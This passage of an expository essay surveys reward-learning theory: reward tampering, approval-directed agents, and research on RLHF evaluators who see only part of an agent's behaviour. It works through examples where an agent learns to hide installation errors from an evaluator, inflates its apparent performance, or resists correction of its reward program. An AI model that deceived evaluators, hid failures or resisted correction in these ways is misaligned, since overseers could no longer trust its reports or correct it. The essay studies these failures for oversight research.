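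Judging plans by the current weights removes the incentive to inflate future rewards. But an agent that foresees the correction has a reason to prevent it, because after the correction it would collect diamonds, which its current weights count as bad. An agent that ignores this change in its behaviour has no reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that an agent can have a reason to influence its reward program only if some chain of causes leads from its actions through the program to the rewards it is maximizing. The result assumes that the reward program doesn't affect the rest of the world. That fails if, for example, other agents can read the program. The agent may then have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

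Another solution is *direct learning*, in which the agent maximizes the intended reward itself and treats whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, such an agent has no reason to influence this evidence except to make it more informative. This avoids tampering by dropping the assumption that the agent receives its reward. The agent is uncertain about its utility and never observes it, so how well it does depends on how much the user can tell it.

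### Regret relative to the user's knowledge

The user may not know the truth either. *Subjective learnability*, the criterion Kosoy mentioned to Demski, allows for this because its benchmark is an ideal agent that knows only what the user knows.

Suppose the donor's new assistant has no information about the charities and doesn't know whether her probability for A is 0.7 or 0.1. Any such assistant risks losing at least a third of a unit a year compared with someone who knows which charity works. Its regret can be much smaller compared with an ideal agent that knows what the donor knows, because it can ask her once and then give to A if she answers 0.7 and to B if she answers 0.1. Even if asking uses up a whole year's gift, its total regret by this second comparison is at most 0.7, however many years it gives.

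This makes learning possible when payoffs are hidden, because the assistant only has to learn what a person can tell it. But if the donor's probability is 0.1 and A is the charity that works, the assistant meets the criterion without doing any good. The criterion also doesn't require the assistant to use knowledge that the donor lacks. Kosoy presented it as an idea, not a finished theory. The assistant would need a way to learn the user's whole picture of the world, and she suggested a general communication protocol for this, partly in natural language, with safeguards against harmful messages.

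### Scores from an overseer

The donor could also score each gift instead of explaining her beliefs. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that picks whichever action it expects to earn the highest score from an overseer. The overseer sees the action a and perhaps some results O, may have private information E, and awards the expected utility given all of these. Before acting, the agent therefore expects a score of

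E[ E[U | a, O, E] | a ] = E[U | a]

Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. The overseer's additional information then cancels out on average by the law of total expectation, because nobody can expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. An agent that maximizes its score therefore also maximizes expected utility, even if nobody ever sees the payoff. The donor would award 0.7 for a gift to A and 0.15 for a gift to B.

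His main question is what happens when the agent and overseer follow different decision theories. *Evidential decision theory* treats an action as evidence about the world, while *causal decision theory* considers only the action's effects. The two disagree about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, evidential decision theory values taking only the closed box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone.

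In Newcomb's problem, suppose the overseer counts the money afterwards and awards that amount as the reward. The agent's own decision theory then determines its choice, so a causal agent takes both boxes. But if the money goes unseen into something the agent values, the overseer can judge only the action, and the overseer's theory determines the choice. An evidential overseer awards 900,000 points for taking one box, and even a causal agent takes one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer gives taking both boxes the higher score, so even an evidential agent takes both.

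Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have the overseer award scores before seeing any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. His analysis covers only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, so it doesn't show how the agent would learn.

### Evaluators who see only part of the result

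In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent often sees more than the people who judge it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case with a mathematical model in which an evaluator compares two runs of the agent and is more likely to prefer the one with the higher *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards. If the evaluator sees everything, the exact frequencies of these preferences determine the difference in return between any two runs, and the choice of policy depends only on these differences.

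An evaluator who sees only part of each run has to judge it by the return they expect given what they saw. Standard training treats this estimate as the true return, so the agent learns to do whatever looks best to the evaluator.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from an evaluator who reads a log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts succeed. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure. An evaluator who gives a hidden failure a probability of only 0.1 values such a log at −0.6. Installing with hidden errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, although its true value is 0. Installing openly is worth 0.5, so the agent learns to hide errors unless the evaluator gives a hidden failure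 a probability above 5/6.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

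They define these errors by comparison with a truly optimal policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the evaluator overestimate returns more and looks better as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it makes the evaluator underestimate returns less but achieves less. For every policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator whose observations depend only on what happened, not on chance. They prove that if training produces a policy that looks better to this evaluator than the optimal one but is worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more than the optimal policy, underestimate it less, or both.

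An agent can show both errors without hiding anything. Suppose the donor's assistant knows from the charities' accounts which one works, while the donor sees only the gift and the thank-you note. She rates gifts to A at 0.7 and gifts to B at 0.15, so the assistant learns to give to A every year. By her prior, this averages 0.7, while using the accounts could average 0.85. Compared with giving to whichever charity works, always giving to A raises her average overestimate from 0 to 0.21 and lowers her average underestimate from 0.315 to 0.21.

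### What the feedback leaves open

Designers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling what the evaluator believes after each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that, with such a model, even unlimited feedback determines the return function only up to a constant and what they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the return function that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs.

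Such changes cancel out in the donor's ratings. She rates a gift to A at 0.7 because it does 1 unit of good if A works and 0 if B works. But she would give the same rating if the gift did 0.7 in both states, or 0.4 if A works and 1.4 if B works, since 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.7. An assistant that knows no more than she does would give to A in all three cases, so the ambiguity does no harm. It can do harm when the assistant knows more than she does. An assistant that has read the accounts and knows that B works, but has settled on the last of these possibilities, would mistakenly give to A because 1.4 is more than the 0.5 that a gift to B achieves.

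Lang and colleagues prove that when a problem has no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. They tested the correction in four simulated cases where standard training failed. It led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also suggest combining cheap partial evaluations with a few expensive complete ones, or letting evaluators question the agent about what it did, which would help only if they could rely on the answers.

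*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends this approach, assuming that returns depend linearly on certain features of the agent's behaviour and that designers can specify a model that covers the evaluator's true beliefs. It also warns that a return function that seems accurate during training can still lead to high regret, because the trained agent will behave in ways that the evaluator hasn't judged. The paper suggests using prior knowledge about human goals to choose between the remaining candidates. In the donor's case, this could exclude the return function in which charity A does more good when it doesn't work.

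Lang and colleagues assume that the agent cannot directly control what the evaluator sees, but they mention the more worrying possibility of a system that manages someone's assets and reports gains that don't exist. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that can affect what a person observes. It defines an action as interfering if a different action would have given the person a more informative observation.

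### The same assumptions without payoff feedback

The donor's preferences satisfy all five of Bowling and colleagues' axioms if each history records which charity works. Each year's reward is then the entry in her table of utilities. But she cannot calculate that reward from her observations, which are only a series of notes, and no designer sends it to her. The axioms therefore justify adding up rewards, but not assuming that the agent receives them.

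If the donor gets no reports, an assistant has no signal to tamper with. If she pays for audits and rewards the assistant based on the results, the assistant can learn which charity works, but it also gains a reason to alter the reports. It has no such reason if it treats the reports only as evidence about a hidden reward.

The donor's scores give the assistant feedback on every gift, but they contain information only about her. If B is the charity that works, an assistant trained on her scores still earns the highest possible score every year by giving to A, even though those gifts do no good. Like thank-you notes, the scores are no evidence about which charity works, however many the assistant receives. A donor whose probability for A was 0.1 could train an assistant to give to B just as reliably.
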